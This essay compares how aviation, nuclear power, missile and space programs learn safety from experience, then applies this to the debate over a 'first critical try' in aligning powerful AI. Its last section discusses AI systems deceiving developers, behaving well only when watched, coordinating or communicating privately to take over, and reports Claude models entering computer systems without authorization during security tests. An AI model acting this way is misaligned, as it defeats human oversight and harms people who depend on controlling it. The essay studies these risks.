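Airliners turn out about as reliable as regulators predict, which is odd if these calculations are so doubtful. Downer argues that regulators are really predicting from the service records of earlier airliners, not from tests. An army knows how reliable its rifles are because it has counted how often they jam. Similarly, the FAA knows how earlier airliners performed, checks that the changes in a new one will do no harm, and expects a similar record.

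This works because of service experience, design stability and recursive practice, which depend on one another. Tests miss some rare combinations of circumstances, which turn up only after airliners have flown many millions of hours. Investigators then have to find out what happened so that engineers can refine the design, which Downer calls recursive practice. The design must otherwise stay much the same, because the lessons tend to be very specific. The Aloha accident's lessons about cracks along a row of rivets in salty air would be of little use to the builder of an aircraft without rivets. Design stability also makes the service record of older aircraft a guide to how new ones will perform. A regulator could predict the accident rate from service experience and design stability alone, but without recursive practice the rate would not improve.

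To keep this stability, manufacturers give up or delay attractive ideas, such as merging the wings and body into a single shape to save fuel. A reviewer for MIT Technology Review, whom Chkoreff (2024) quotes in *How to De-Bollocks Cryptography?*, thought this might be the book's "most interesting and counterintuitive" point. AI developers, who replace their models every few months, would find such restraint even harder. Li, in *The Recursive Cycle for Ultra Reliability*, a summary of the book, gives equal weight to the market. An unsafe airliner loses its maker sales while the people who approved it are still in their jobs, so they have a reason to be careful. But concern for sales may also discourage safety fixes, and it may be one reason the FAA ordered no changes to the DC-10's cargo door after Windsor.

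### Concorde's one crash

Concorde shows what happens when an airliner's designers depart from established designs. It cruised at 1,354 miles an hour, which required a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude. Only 14 entered service, and they carried passengers from 1976 without a fatal accident for 24 years. On July 25, 2000, an Air France Concorde taking off from Paris ran over an 18-inch strip of titanium, setting off a chain of failures that killed 113 people, according to Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture*.

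Concorde's clean record before that day was weak evidence that it was safe. Downer estimates that it made about 50,000 flights over its career. By the rule of three, 50,000 flights without a crash are consistent with a true rate of up to 60 crashes per million flights, about 160 times the rate at which airlines were losing the Boeing 737s built in the 1980s and 1990s.

Downer says Concorde made 50,000 flights while the 737 made 232 million over the same period, but both figures look wrong. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2004) lists one Concorde destroyed, a rate of 11.36 per million departures, which implies about 88,000 flights. The same calculation gives about 100 million flights for the first two generations of 737. It doesn't work for the third generation, which had lost no aircraft. But that generation had been in service for only about six years,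 and it could not have made the other 132 million flights, since all Boeing's jets together had made 354 million since 1959. Both apparent errors make Concorde look worse against the 737.

The table gives the number of aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond economic repair and the range of true rates consistent with that number at 95% confidence. Except for Downer's, I calculated the flight totals from Boeing's rates.

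| Aircraft | Flights | Aircraft lost | Losses per million flights | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concorde, Downer's count | 50,000 | 1 | 20 | 0.5 to 111 |
| Concorde, Boeing's rate | 88,000 | 1 | 11.4 | 0.3 to 63 |
| 737-100 and -200, to 2003 | 54 million | 72 | 1.33 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| 737-300 to -500, to 2003 | 46 million | 17 | 0.37 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 737-600 to -900, to 2025 | 144 million | 23 | 0.16 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

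Downer calls Concorde an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional airliners. That is right as a best estimate, but a single crash cannot prove it. If Concorde had been as safe as the second-generation 737, the chance of losing at least one aircraft in 88,000 flights would have been about 3%. If it had been as safe as the first 737s, which date from the same era, the chance would have been about 11%. So Concorde was probably more dangerous than other airliners flying in 2000, but we can't tell by how much.

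The crash is also an imperfect example of too little experience. French investigators counted 57 earlier cases of Concorde tires bursting or losing pressure, six of which punctured a fuel tank, so even a small fleet had flown enough to reveal this hazard. Regulators withdrew Concorde's certificate only after the deaths in Paris, and the aircraft stayed on the ground for more than a year while engineers modified it.

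### Reactors, few and varied

Nuclear reactors also have too little operating experience, and their failures can do far more harm. According to Li, about 450 reactors had run for a total of about 17,000 years by 2019. That is roughly 150 million hours, which the world's jets now fly in two years. Even if no reactor had ever melted down, by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one meltdown per 5,700 reactor-years. To show that the rate is below one per 100,000 reactor-years, the same 450 reactors would have to run for about 670 years without a meltdown.

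Downer cites estimates that nuclear reactors have had one serious meltdown for every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years. The figure depends partly on whether the 2011 Fukushima accident, in which three reactors melted down, counts as one meltdown or three. At one per 3,000 reactor-years, a world with 450 reactors would have a meltdown about every seven years on average.

Reactors also differ from one another much more than airliners do. Some use ordinary water under pressure, others boiling water, heavy water or gas. Each type has gone through several generations, and builders adapt individual plants to the local risk of earthquakes and floods. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts argued that those accidents had little bearing on reactors of other designs. Downer replies that if the designs differ too much for the accidents to count as evidence, other designs' years without accidents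 cannot count either.

Downer concludes that reactor regulators have to rely on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to rely on them. He expects reactors to be less reliable than official figures suggest, and wants governments to plan for meltdowns instead of treating them as too improbable to consider. In the United States, evacuation plans assumed small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima the regulator's fallout models stopped at 50 miles. He leaves open whether countries should use nuclear power.

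### What operators learned from Three Mile Island

Reactor operators have learned more from experience than one might expect from so few accidents. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 had a clear precursor. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water, as the crew at Three Mile Island later did. The Ohio reactor was running at low power, and its crew closed off the leak in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island.

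After the accident, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates reports of such events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began estimating how close each serious event had come to a meltdown. Operators trained their crews on better simulators and rewrote emergency procedures so that a crew could respond to what the instruments showed without first diagnosing the fault.

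Downer accepts that the nuclear industry learns some lessons. After Fukushima, for example, designers are unlikely to put all of a plant's backup generators underground again. But he thinks such lessons are broad, while aviation's lessons concern details that matter only in unusual circumstances. Three Mile Island doesn't fit that distinction well, since part of the lesson was about how one manufacturer's reactors behaved with one valve stuck open. His argument is stronger on whether the effect of these lessons can be measured. The changes after 1979 very likely made reactors safer, but meltdowns are too rare to measure by how much.

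The variety of reactors is also partly a choice. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues) attributes the United States' historical mandate of one basic design to politics rather than physics. France built most of its reactors in a few standard series. When its operator found cracks in the cooling pipes of one reactor in 2021, it shut down others of the same series to check them, much as an airline would ground planes of the same model.

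Leveson and colleagues were answering the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in some complex technologies. They also consider backups among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the hazard. For example, a reactor that could cool itself without pumps would not need generators that fail independently. Its designers would still have to rely on tests and models to show that the cooling worked, so this would reduce Downer's problem without removing it.

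### Can earlier evidence make up for short tests?

Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to combine a short test with what they already know. They start with an estimate based on similar equipment and update it with each new result. Suppose earlier pumps ran for 10 million hours with one failure, and a new model runs for 100,000 hours without failing. In the simplest version of the calculation, the estimate becomes one failure in 10.1 million hours, a change of only 1%. Nearly all the confidence in that estimate comes from the older pumps' record and the engineers' judgment that the new model is similar enough to them.

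Without that earlier experience, the engineers learn very little from the test. If they start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after 100,000 hours without a failure, the chance of getting through the next 100,000 is only one in two.

Bayesian methods depend on a long record and a stable design, so they support Downer's account of how aviation regulators succeed. These methods can still help with reactors, because plants of different designs use many similar pumps and valves, which gives engineers far more experience with the parts than with any one type of reactor. Engineers have much less evidence about how parts fail together. Fukushima's safety assessments had wrongly treated its backup generators as independent, and the tsunami disabled nearly all of them at once.

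### How much can a stable design change?

Airliners have changed more than the term "design stability" implies. Since the late 1980s, many have used fly-by-wire controls, in which computers interpret the pilot's commands and send them electrically to the control surfaces. More recent ones have wings and fuselages made largely of carbon-fiber composites. Downer replies that military aircraft had already used both for decades. He acknowledges research by Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi, who found that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as radical, but he takes this as a sign of the engineers' caution. This reply is unsatisfying because, if engineers' alarm at a change shows only their caution, it is hard to see what evidence could show that the change was large.

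Accident records suggest that fly-by-wire did no lasting harm. By the end of 2003, the fly-by-wire Airbus A320 family had lost 0.51 aircraft per million flights, compared with 0.37 for the second-generation 737, a difference that could easily be chance. By the end of 2025, the A320 family's rate was 0.17, almost the same as the third-generation 737's 0.16, according to Boeing. The record of the largely composite Boeing 787 is harder to interpret because Boeing's count of zero losses excludes the Air India 787 that crashed in June 2025. Boeing left it out because an international study group had classified the cause as unknown.

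The 787's batteries are better evidence for Downer. They were a lithium-ion type new to large airliners, and Boeing had estimated that one would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, batteries on two aircraft gave off smoke within ten days of each other, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. At Boeing's estimated rate, fewer than 0.01 such events would have been expected by then. The FAA grounded the 787 until Boeing redesigned the battery installation.

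Keeping a design stable can cause trouble too. Boeing based the 737 MAX on an airframe from the 1960s, fitted larger engines farther forward, and added MCAS so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. Downer attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, so he does not count them as rational accidents. He sees them as signs that Boeing's managers have lost the engineering culture that the company's reliability depended on. He also admits that no regulator can define a light modification exactly. This is a serious problem for his account, because regulators have to decide whether a change is small before the aircraft has any service record. They misjudged the changes to the MAX, as they had the 707's steel-skinned tail.

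## Ballistic missiles and space probes: engineering without a second attempt

The engineers who built the first long-range missiles and space probes had little service experience to draw on. Leveson (2013), in *An Introduction to System Safety*, points out that airliner and reactor makers changed their designs slowly, while missile and space programs kept introducing unproven technology with few chances to test it. A single failure could destroy a probe that had taken years to build, or set off a nuclear warhead. These engineers therefore used analysis and rehearsal to try to find faults before they caused accidents.

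### After fly-fix-fly

In its early decades the US Air Force learned about safety much as airlines did. It investigated its crashes, most of which it blamed on the pilot, then corrected what had gone wrong and flew again. Engineers call this practice "fly-fix-fly".

The Atlas F was a nuclear missile kept in an underground silo, so investigators could not blame its accidents on a pilot. Four of the Air Force's 71 Atlas Fs blew up in their silos during tests within 18 months of the missile entering service in the early 1960s. According to Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, investigators traced many of the early missile losses to faults in design, operations and management. Each engineer had looked after the reliability of one component, and nobody had been responsible for how the components worked together.

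The Air Force might eventually have learned through fly-fix-fly how to fuel a missile without blowing it up. But it could not safely learn to prevent accidental launches that way, because one launch could kill millions of people and start a war before anyone could fix the fault. For its next missile, the Minuteman, the Air Force wrote a formal safety program into the contract, for the first time on a weapon. The method became known as system safety. In 1969 the Defense Department extended it to all the armed services in a military standard, MIL-STD-882. Later guides, such as the US Air Force's *Air Force System Safety Handbook*, build on it.

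Engineers using the method start by listing hazards while the design is still on paper. Leveson estimates that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety come at this early stage, when it costs least to remove a hazard. They then rank each hazard by how bad the result could be and how likely it is. The 2012 edition of the standard combines the two rankings like this:

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
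|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Catastrophic" includes any hazard that could kill someone, and "improbable" means a chance of less than one in a million over the item's life. A catastrophic hazard can rank as a low risk only if the designers eliminate it.

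Designers should remove a hazard if they can. Otherwise they should reduce the risk by changing the design, then by adding safety devices, then warnings, and only last by relying on procedures and training. The viewing port that McDonnell Douglas added to the DC-10's cargo door was a weak remedy by this standard, because it relied on a baggage handler to look through it. Engineers then verify that each remedy works, and an official formally accepts the remaining risk.

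Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in about 1962 to find the hazards in the Minuteman missile's launch controls. They began with the event they wanted to prevent, such as an unintended launch, and worked backward to every combination of faults that could cause it. The tree might show that one damaged wire would both send a false launch signal and release the safety lock. Multiplying the chances of the two faults would then greatly understate the risk, because the faults are not independent.

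The exercise is useful mainly for finding the wire. Leveson is wary of the probabilities because engineers rarely have good figures for design mistakes, and if they knew enough about a mistake to calculate its probability, they should correct it instead. A system can also fail when nothing in it has broken. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early, although the sensors and software both worked as specified.

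### Viking 1

NASA had used system safety since the 1960s but still lost probes to faults that better analysis might have caught. Two of these probes, Viking 1 and Mars Observer, are well known in debates about AI because the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses them as analogies.

The Viking 1 lander touched down on Mars on July 20, 1976, and by 1982 it was the only one of the four Viking spacecraft still working. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) lost it. One of the lander's two radio receivers had failed. The other was permanently connected to a dish antenna, so commands could reach the lander only while an onboard program kept that antenna pointed at Earth.

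The batteries were also wearing out, and engineers wrote new instructions for charging them. A ground station in Australia sent the instructions on November 19, 1982, and the lander never transmitted again. NASA's website gives the date as November 11, but JPL's log of the recovery effort supports November 19.

At first the engineers suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch. Within a week they discovered that they had written the charging instructions over the antenna's pointing data in the lander's memory. The pointing software itself survived, although popular accounts say the update overwrote it. It apparently went on steering the antenna, using battery settings as directions. The engineers knew how to fix the error, but they had to send the correction through the same antenna, which their mistake had pointed away from Earth.

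The engineers worked out from the battery settings where the antenna should be pointing, and looked for moments when it might sweep past Earth. They also transmitted at high power, calculating that the signal would be strong enough even if it reached the dish from the side. In early December they found they had left a required sequence out of three sets of commands, making them useless. In February they sent 312 commands in one session. None of these attempts worked, and they gave up in March, although JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) announced a plan to listen once more on May 5. Nobody knows what state the lander was in by then. The engineers thought low voltage might have switched off its computer, and the February commands included some meant to restart it.

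JPL engineers had foreseen that the lander's last receiver might fail, so in January 1982 they had loaded a backup program that would make the lander transmit by itself if it received no commands for about eight weeks. But the backup used the same antenna and the same pointing data, so it could not help when those were the problem. A fault tree should reveal this kind of shared weakness.

The mission also had few resources. NASA had retired the computers that once sent Viking's commands automatically, so station staff loaded the commands by hand, and only a small team remained to design them. Mudgway does not blame the error on these cuts, but a simple check of the memory addresses would have caught it.

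### Mars Observer

Mars Observer left Earth on September 25, 1992. On August 21, 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars, it began pressurizing its fuel tanks. To do this it had to fire small explosive charges that opened valves. Controllers worried that the shock might damage the radio transmitter, so they had programmed the spacecraft to switch it off for ten minutes, but the transmitter never came back on.

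NASA appointed an outside board to find out why. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) had no wreckage and no data from the moment of failure. It listed about 60 ways the spacecraft could have failed and eliminated those that did not fit, such as faults that would have had to happen by chance during one 14-minute silence in an eleven-month flight.

The board's most probable explanation was a leak. The engines burned a fuel and an oxidizer that ignite on contact, and helium from a shared tank pushed both toward the engines. The board thought a little oxidizer had seeped back during the flight through one-way valves meant to stop it, then condensed in the shared tubing. When the explosive valves opened, the helium would have driven it into the fuel line, where it would have ignited and burst the tube. Escaping gas would then have spun the spacecraft too fast to communicate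 or keep its batteries charged.

After the loss, JPL tested valves of the same kind and found that one or two grams of oxidizer could have leaked through in eleven months, even if every valve was working properly. The board calculated that 20 milligrams could release enough heat to make a centimeter of the titanium tube lose nearly all its strength. But when Air Force researchers mixed the two liquids in similar plumbing, most tests produced no surge in pressure. One test with four grams produced a surge of 4,500 pounds per square inch. The board could not prove its explanation and did not rule out several others, including a short circuit. It had found three of ten power diodes misaligned in the spacecraft's spare power unit.

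The valves had flown only on satellites near Earth, where they did not have to hold back oxidizer for months in the cold. The manufacturer had approved them for Mars Observer because of that record. JPL's leak tests took no more than about 300 hours, so engineers could have found the leakage before launch if they had thought to look for it. They could not have reproduced eleven months of weightlessness, but they did not need to do so to detect the leakage.

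Two precautions had made matters worse. JPL originally planned to pressurize the tanks five days after launch. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994) dates the decision to wait until Mars to February 1992. The board says JPL wanted to avoid a problem seen on Viking, in which traces of leaked propellant formed salts that could make a pressure regulator leak. The delay reduced that risk but gave the oxidizer eleven months to seep. Switching off the transmitter protected it from a danger the board considered very unlikely, but removed the best chance of learning what happened. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*, which reports the findings of the laboratory's own review, also says the silence made the cause especially hard to determine. The board thought controllers might have caught and corrected the fault if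 they had left the transmitter on and pressurized the tanks one step at a time.

NASA still learned from the loss of Mars Observer. Its *Spacecraft Lessons Learned Reporting System* (1995) uses Mars Observer as its example of a documented lesson and tells engineers to review every inherited design against the conditions of its new mission. NASA also had the staff and money to try again. It sent spares of most of the lost instruments to Mars on Mars Global Surveyor, which worked for nine years. NASA lost that probe too, in 2006, after controllers wrote an antenna-pointing update to the wrong place in its memory. NASA could recover from losing Viking 1 and Mars Observer even though both probes were beyond repair.

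### Reaching the Moon in stages

Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were the first people to land on the Moon, on July 20, 1969. NASA had arranged its earlier flights so that as little as possible would be new that day, even though the landing seems like the best example of engineers getting something right the first time.

Astronauts had practiced meeting and docking with other spacecraft on the Gemini flights of 1965 and 1966. Robotic Surveyor probes had shown that the Moon's surface would bear a lander's weight. NASA then tested the Apollo equipment in steps:

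| Flight | Date | What was new | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 4 | November 1967 | The complete Saturn V rocket | None |
| Apollo 5 | January 1968 | The lunar lander, in Earth orbit | None |
| Apollo 6 | April 1968 | A second Saturn V test | None |
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | The main spacecraft with people aboard | 3 |
| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | A flight around the Moon | 3 |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | The lander with people aboard, in Earth orbit | 3 |
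| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | A descent to about nine miles above the Moon | 3 |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | The landing | 3 |

The uncrewed Apollo 6 flight showed the value of this approach. The rocket shook violently, two engines shut down early and another would not restart. Engineers fixed the faults before the next Saturn V flight, which carried a crew. Ground rehearsals helped too. Less than two weeks before Apollo 11's launch, controllers in a simulation wrongly called off a landing because of a computer alarm. Afterward they worked out which alarms they could safely ignore, and when similar alarms appeared during the real descent, they recognized them and let Armstrong continue.

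NASA sometimes took large steps. George Mueller, who ran its human spaceflight program, had all the Saturn V's stages fly together on the rocket's first launch instead of testing them one at a time. Apollo 8 went to the Moon without a lander, so the crew would have had no lifeboat if the main engine had failed.

Three astronauts had also died in the program before any of these flights. On January 27, 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in the first Apollo spacecraft when fire broke out in the cabin. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inward, so the rising pressure held it shut. Managers had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket carried no fuel, and NASA had used pure oxygen on its earlier crewed flights without a fire. After the accident, NASA redesigned the hatch,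 replaced flammable materials and added nitrogen to the cabin air before launch. It also hired Jerome Lederer, an aviation safety expert, who set up a system safety program modeled largely on the Air Force's.

So Apollo's engineers, like aviation's, learned partly from deaths. And if Apollo 11 had crashed, NASA would still have had the radio data, the engineers and another Saturn V almost ready to fly. The landing is good evidence that staged tests can make a first attempt likely to succeed, but weaker evidence about projects where no smaller step resembles the final one, or where a final failure would leave nobody to try again.

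### Can an organization do without errors?

Missile crews and air traffic controllers have to get things right every day, long after the designers have finished. In the 1980s the political scientist Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley began studying organizations that seemed to manage this, including air traffic control and two aircraft carriers. La Porte thought ordinary trial and error was no use to them for their worst hazards, because they might not get another try after the first serious error. The organizations instead tried to avoid serious errors through expertise, constant attention to small problems and a willingness to learn from them.

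Leveson and colleagues doubt that these examples show as much as they seem to. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. The carriers were operating in peacetime, when they could delay or divert a landing. La Porte's organizations may therefore owe much of their safety record to having more than one chance.

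Aaron Wildavsky, also a political scientist at Berkeley, opposed trial without error as a rule for society. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he argued that people often discover what is dangerous only by trying things, and that banning any trial that might go wrong also blocks inventions that would make life safer. Money spent guarding against imagined dangers can't be spent on unexpected ones. Jet engines support his case, since they brought new hazards but failed less often than piston engines. So does Mars Observer, whose controllers took two precautions that probably did more harm than good.

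But Wildavsky's argument works best for trials that are small, numerous and reversible. He accepted that prevention makes sense when people can predict a danger and know how to stop it. An accidental nuclear launch is a predictable danger, and saved money would not help much afterward. The hard case is a danger that people cannot predict well and could not recover from. Apollo's engineers dealt with a milder version of it by making mistakes where the consequences were tolerable, an approach that combines some of La Porte's caution with some of Wildavsky's experimentation.

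Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested La Porte's optimism against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses, even though nobody had ever set off a nuclear weapon by accident, which seemed to support La Porte. On October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. The alarm spread to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing the car's lights. Three days later, radar operators mistakenly reported a missile heading from Cuba toward Florida, because someone had been running a test tape just as a satellite came into view.

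In January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the American air base at Thule, Greenland. Its crew had been watching the base's warning radar so that, if contact was lost, commanders could tell a breakdown from a Soviet attack. The bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. A nuclear explosion could have been mistaken for a Soviet attack.

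As Leveson and colleagues observe, one could read Sagan's cases as proof of how lucky the United States was or of how well its defenses worked. At Thule, design probably prevented a nuclear explosion, since engineers had built the bombs so that an accidental blast in the conventional explosives would not start a nuclear one. At Volk Field, an officer used a car to stop the incident, a safeguard no designer had planned. The long record does not settle the matter either, because by the rule of three, about 80 years without an accidental nuclear explosion are consistent with a true rate as high as one every 27 years.

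Sagan also found that the military learned poorly from these events, because secrecy and fear of blame kept reports from spreading and commanders often treated a narrow escape as a success. Spacecraft engineers have had similar trouble. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson found complacency, confused responsibility and poor communication behind several technically different losses. Leveson (2020) extends this to the systems that control nuclear weapons today. She thinks they would have to be simple to be trustworthy, and doubts that the Defense Department will choose simplicity. Even simple systems would need good management, and poor management contributed at least as much as faulty technology to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

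## Could an AI failure be irrecoverable? The dispute over a first critical try

When NASA lost Viking 1 and Mars Observer, the engineers who had built them were safe on Earth and could build another probe. Some researchers think a powerful enough AI system could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to try again. Their argument runs as follows:

1. At some point an AI system, or a group of them, will be able to disempower humanity, either by killing people or by permanently taking control away from them.
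2. If the system is misaligned at that point, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, it may use that ability, and nobody will be able to correct it.
3. The learning loop then stops, because there is no later system to which anyone can apply the lesson.
4. Developers must therefore get alignment right the first time, using only what they have learned from systems that could not have taken over.

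Researchers call this first time the "first critical try". Many people accept that the conclusion follows from the premises even though they disagree about how dangerous AI is. They argue about whether the first premise will ever come true and how much developers can learn before it does.

### From trial and error to the first critical try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the general point before modern AI, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Bostrom wrote that people have learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and earthquakes by trial and error, but that with an existential risk "there is no opportunity to learn from errors". Governments would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before it had ever happened, and the FAA found it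 hard to justify paying to prevent even cargo fires, which had already happened.

One of Bostrom's examples was a badly programmed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Its developers ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Another example was the first atomic bomb test, which some physicists feared might ignite the atmosphere. The test could not have done so, but the physicists had to decide whether to go ahead based on what they knew then.

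Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the point to AI in a 2022 essay known as the "List of Lethalities". He thought that with unlimited retries, people would find out within a hundred years which ideas for aligning a powerful AI worked, but he did not expect them to succeed on the first critical try, especially with a deadline. He estimated that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be too. He said he would settle for a system that could do something very useful and had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

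His pessimism rests partly on how developers train AI. They let a model produce outputs, then reward the good ones and correct the bad ones. They cannot do this with an output that would kill them, so they have to train the model where mistakes are safe and hope it still behaves well where a mistake could be fatal.

Some problems may also appear only in more capable systems. A model cannot strategically deceive its developers until it understands a good deal about them. Yudkowsky guessed that this kind of deception would arise about halfway through the problems that a superintelligence would present. If so, the rest would first appear in systems that might already be deceiving their developers. Researchers could try to provoke these later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to predict which ones to provoke, reproduce them accurately, and find remedies that still worked in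 stronger systems.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject, which he suggested calling the "irretrievability problem", in 2026 because he thought his critics kept answering a claim he had not made. He agreed that developers learn from earlier systems, as NASA learned from earlier probes, but argued that they may not learn enough.

Besides the two lost probes, his main example was the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building in 1929 based on its experience of the First World War. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, although some of their war games had suggested otherwise. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes, and France surrendered six weeks later. The French army could learn from losing a skirmish, but it had no chance to redesign the line after the invasion.

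The example shows that people can prepare seriously, learn from experience and still fail, but not that a first try usually fails. Germany also had only one chance at that invasion, and it succeeded. France lost because of what happened away from the forts, which historians point out did much of what French planners wanted by pushing any German attack north into Belgium.

### Four ways to gain a decisive advantage

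In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to separate the parts of the argument that are true by definition from the parts that need evidence. A failure can be irrecoverable without being likely. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because if the water is poisoned and kills them, they can't learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly safe.

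Carlsmith added that developers can learn from failures short of catastrophe, for example by catching an AI system trying to seize power. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time by practicing in safer but similar conditions, as NASA did before the Moon landing. Someone who is worried about AI in particular has to think that no safe conditions will be similar enough to the dangerous ones.

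Carlsmith used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the ability to take over the world if one tries. Until AI systems have it, people are safe whatever the systems want. Afterward, people depend on the systems not wanting to take over. Developers may not notice when this change happens. Getting through it once may not be enough either, because somebody may then build a more powerful system. Carlsmith distinguished four forms of the advantage:

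| Form | Who could take over | Can people prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI system acting alone | Plausibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
| Coordination | Several systems acting together | With more difficulty, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several systems that seek power at about the same time, without a joint plan | With more difficulty still, because stopping the systems from communicating is not enough |
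| Long-term correlation | Several systems that seek power separately over a longer period | More easily than in the short term, because people have time to deal with each one |

Using AI systems to keep any one of them from taking over makes it more likely that they could take over together. A bank that faces a superhuman AI hacker may need a superhuman AI to defend it, and an army may need AI weapons to match its enemy's. Carlsmith suggested relying where possible on tools that do not pursue goals of their own, and on defenses that take fewer resources than the attacks they stop. He also suggested denying AI systems private ways to communicate, which he thought could work for systems somewhat more capable than people, but doubted would work for much more capable ones.

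AI systems that cannot communicate might still act at the same time. A war or natural disaster could give many of them a better chance of seizing power. One system's visible attempt could also prompt others to join in, much as people join a rebellion once it has started. Downer describes a similar danger in aircraft and rockets, where several parts can fail from a shared cause. If thousands of AI systems are copies of one model, they all share any flaw in its training, just as both computers on the Ariane 5 rocket had the same fault.

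Carlsmith's analysis also shows that a first critical try could happen gradually, though the phrase suggests a single event like a rocket launch, with a date and a countdown. Only the unilateral form is much like that. The other forms could develop as companies and governments handed more work to AI, and it might be hard to say afterward which decision had been the critical one.

### Doubts about a takeover

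Other researchers think such a takeover is implausible. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued this by comparing AI to aviation. He wrote that nobody could have made long-haul jets safe before the turbojet existed. Jets became safe through decades of careful engineering and refinement, and he expected the same of AI. He also thought that systems smarter than people were a long way off. That view now looks mistaken, but his comparison does not depend on it.

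He was right that jets became safe through refinement, but that refinement depended partly on fatal crashes. Engineers could learn from those crashes only because the industry survived them. The comparison holds only if AI failures will also be survivable, which is the point in dispute.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people will decide how much power to give to AI. A company would want a system to prove reliable in less important work before trusting it with critical decisions, as most organizations do with new technology and new employees. This should catch an unreliable system, but it may miss one that behaves well because it is being watched. AI systems can also take access that nobody gave them. Anthropic's *Improving our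 alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems without authorization during security tests.

A misaligned AI would also face a critical first try, because it could not practice taking over the world, and if it failed, people would learn what it had been planning. This is a good reason to doubt that the first attempt would succeed. It is less reassuring about later attempts, because companies might well keep building AI after stopping one, and people would have to stop every attempt to prevent a takeover.

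Paul Christiano, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, partly agrees with Yudkowsky. In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepted that AI systems could disempower people abruptly, but thought it very unlikely that one extraordinarily powerful system would do so out of nowhere. He argued that before any AI could overpower humanity with microscopic machines, as in some of Yudkowsky's scenarios, slightly weaker systems would have either killed people in more ordinary ways or greatly improved human technology.

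### Learning something and learning enough

Christiano accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but denied that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. Researchers can already build small models that show particular kinds of misalignment and test remedies on them. Christiano also saw no need for a sudden jump from weak to strong systems, since developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more capable.

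He thought institutions were the greater difficulty. In most fields, engineers who have not solved a problem find out because their product does not work. A company may be able to build and sell very useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces it to solve the problem in time. Airliner makers face more pressure because crashes cost them sales.

Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics and now a researcher at Anthropic, had privately written a similar list of objections. He argued that talk of a first critical try understated the value of the tries that are not critical. AI systems would probably attempt deception before they were good at it, giving researchers a chance to study it. Marks was also more hopeful than Christiano about commercial pressure. Nobody can sell a system for running a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things, so companies may have to solve some alignment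 problems to make money.

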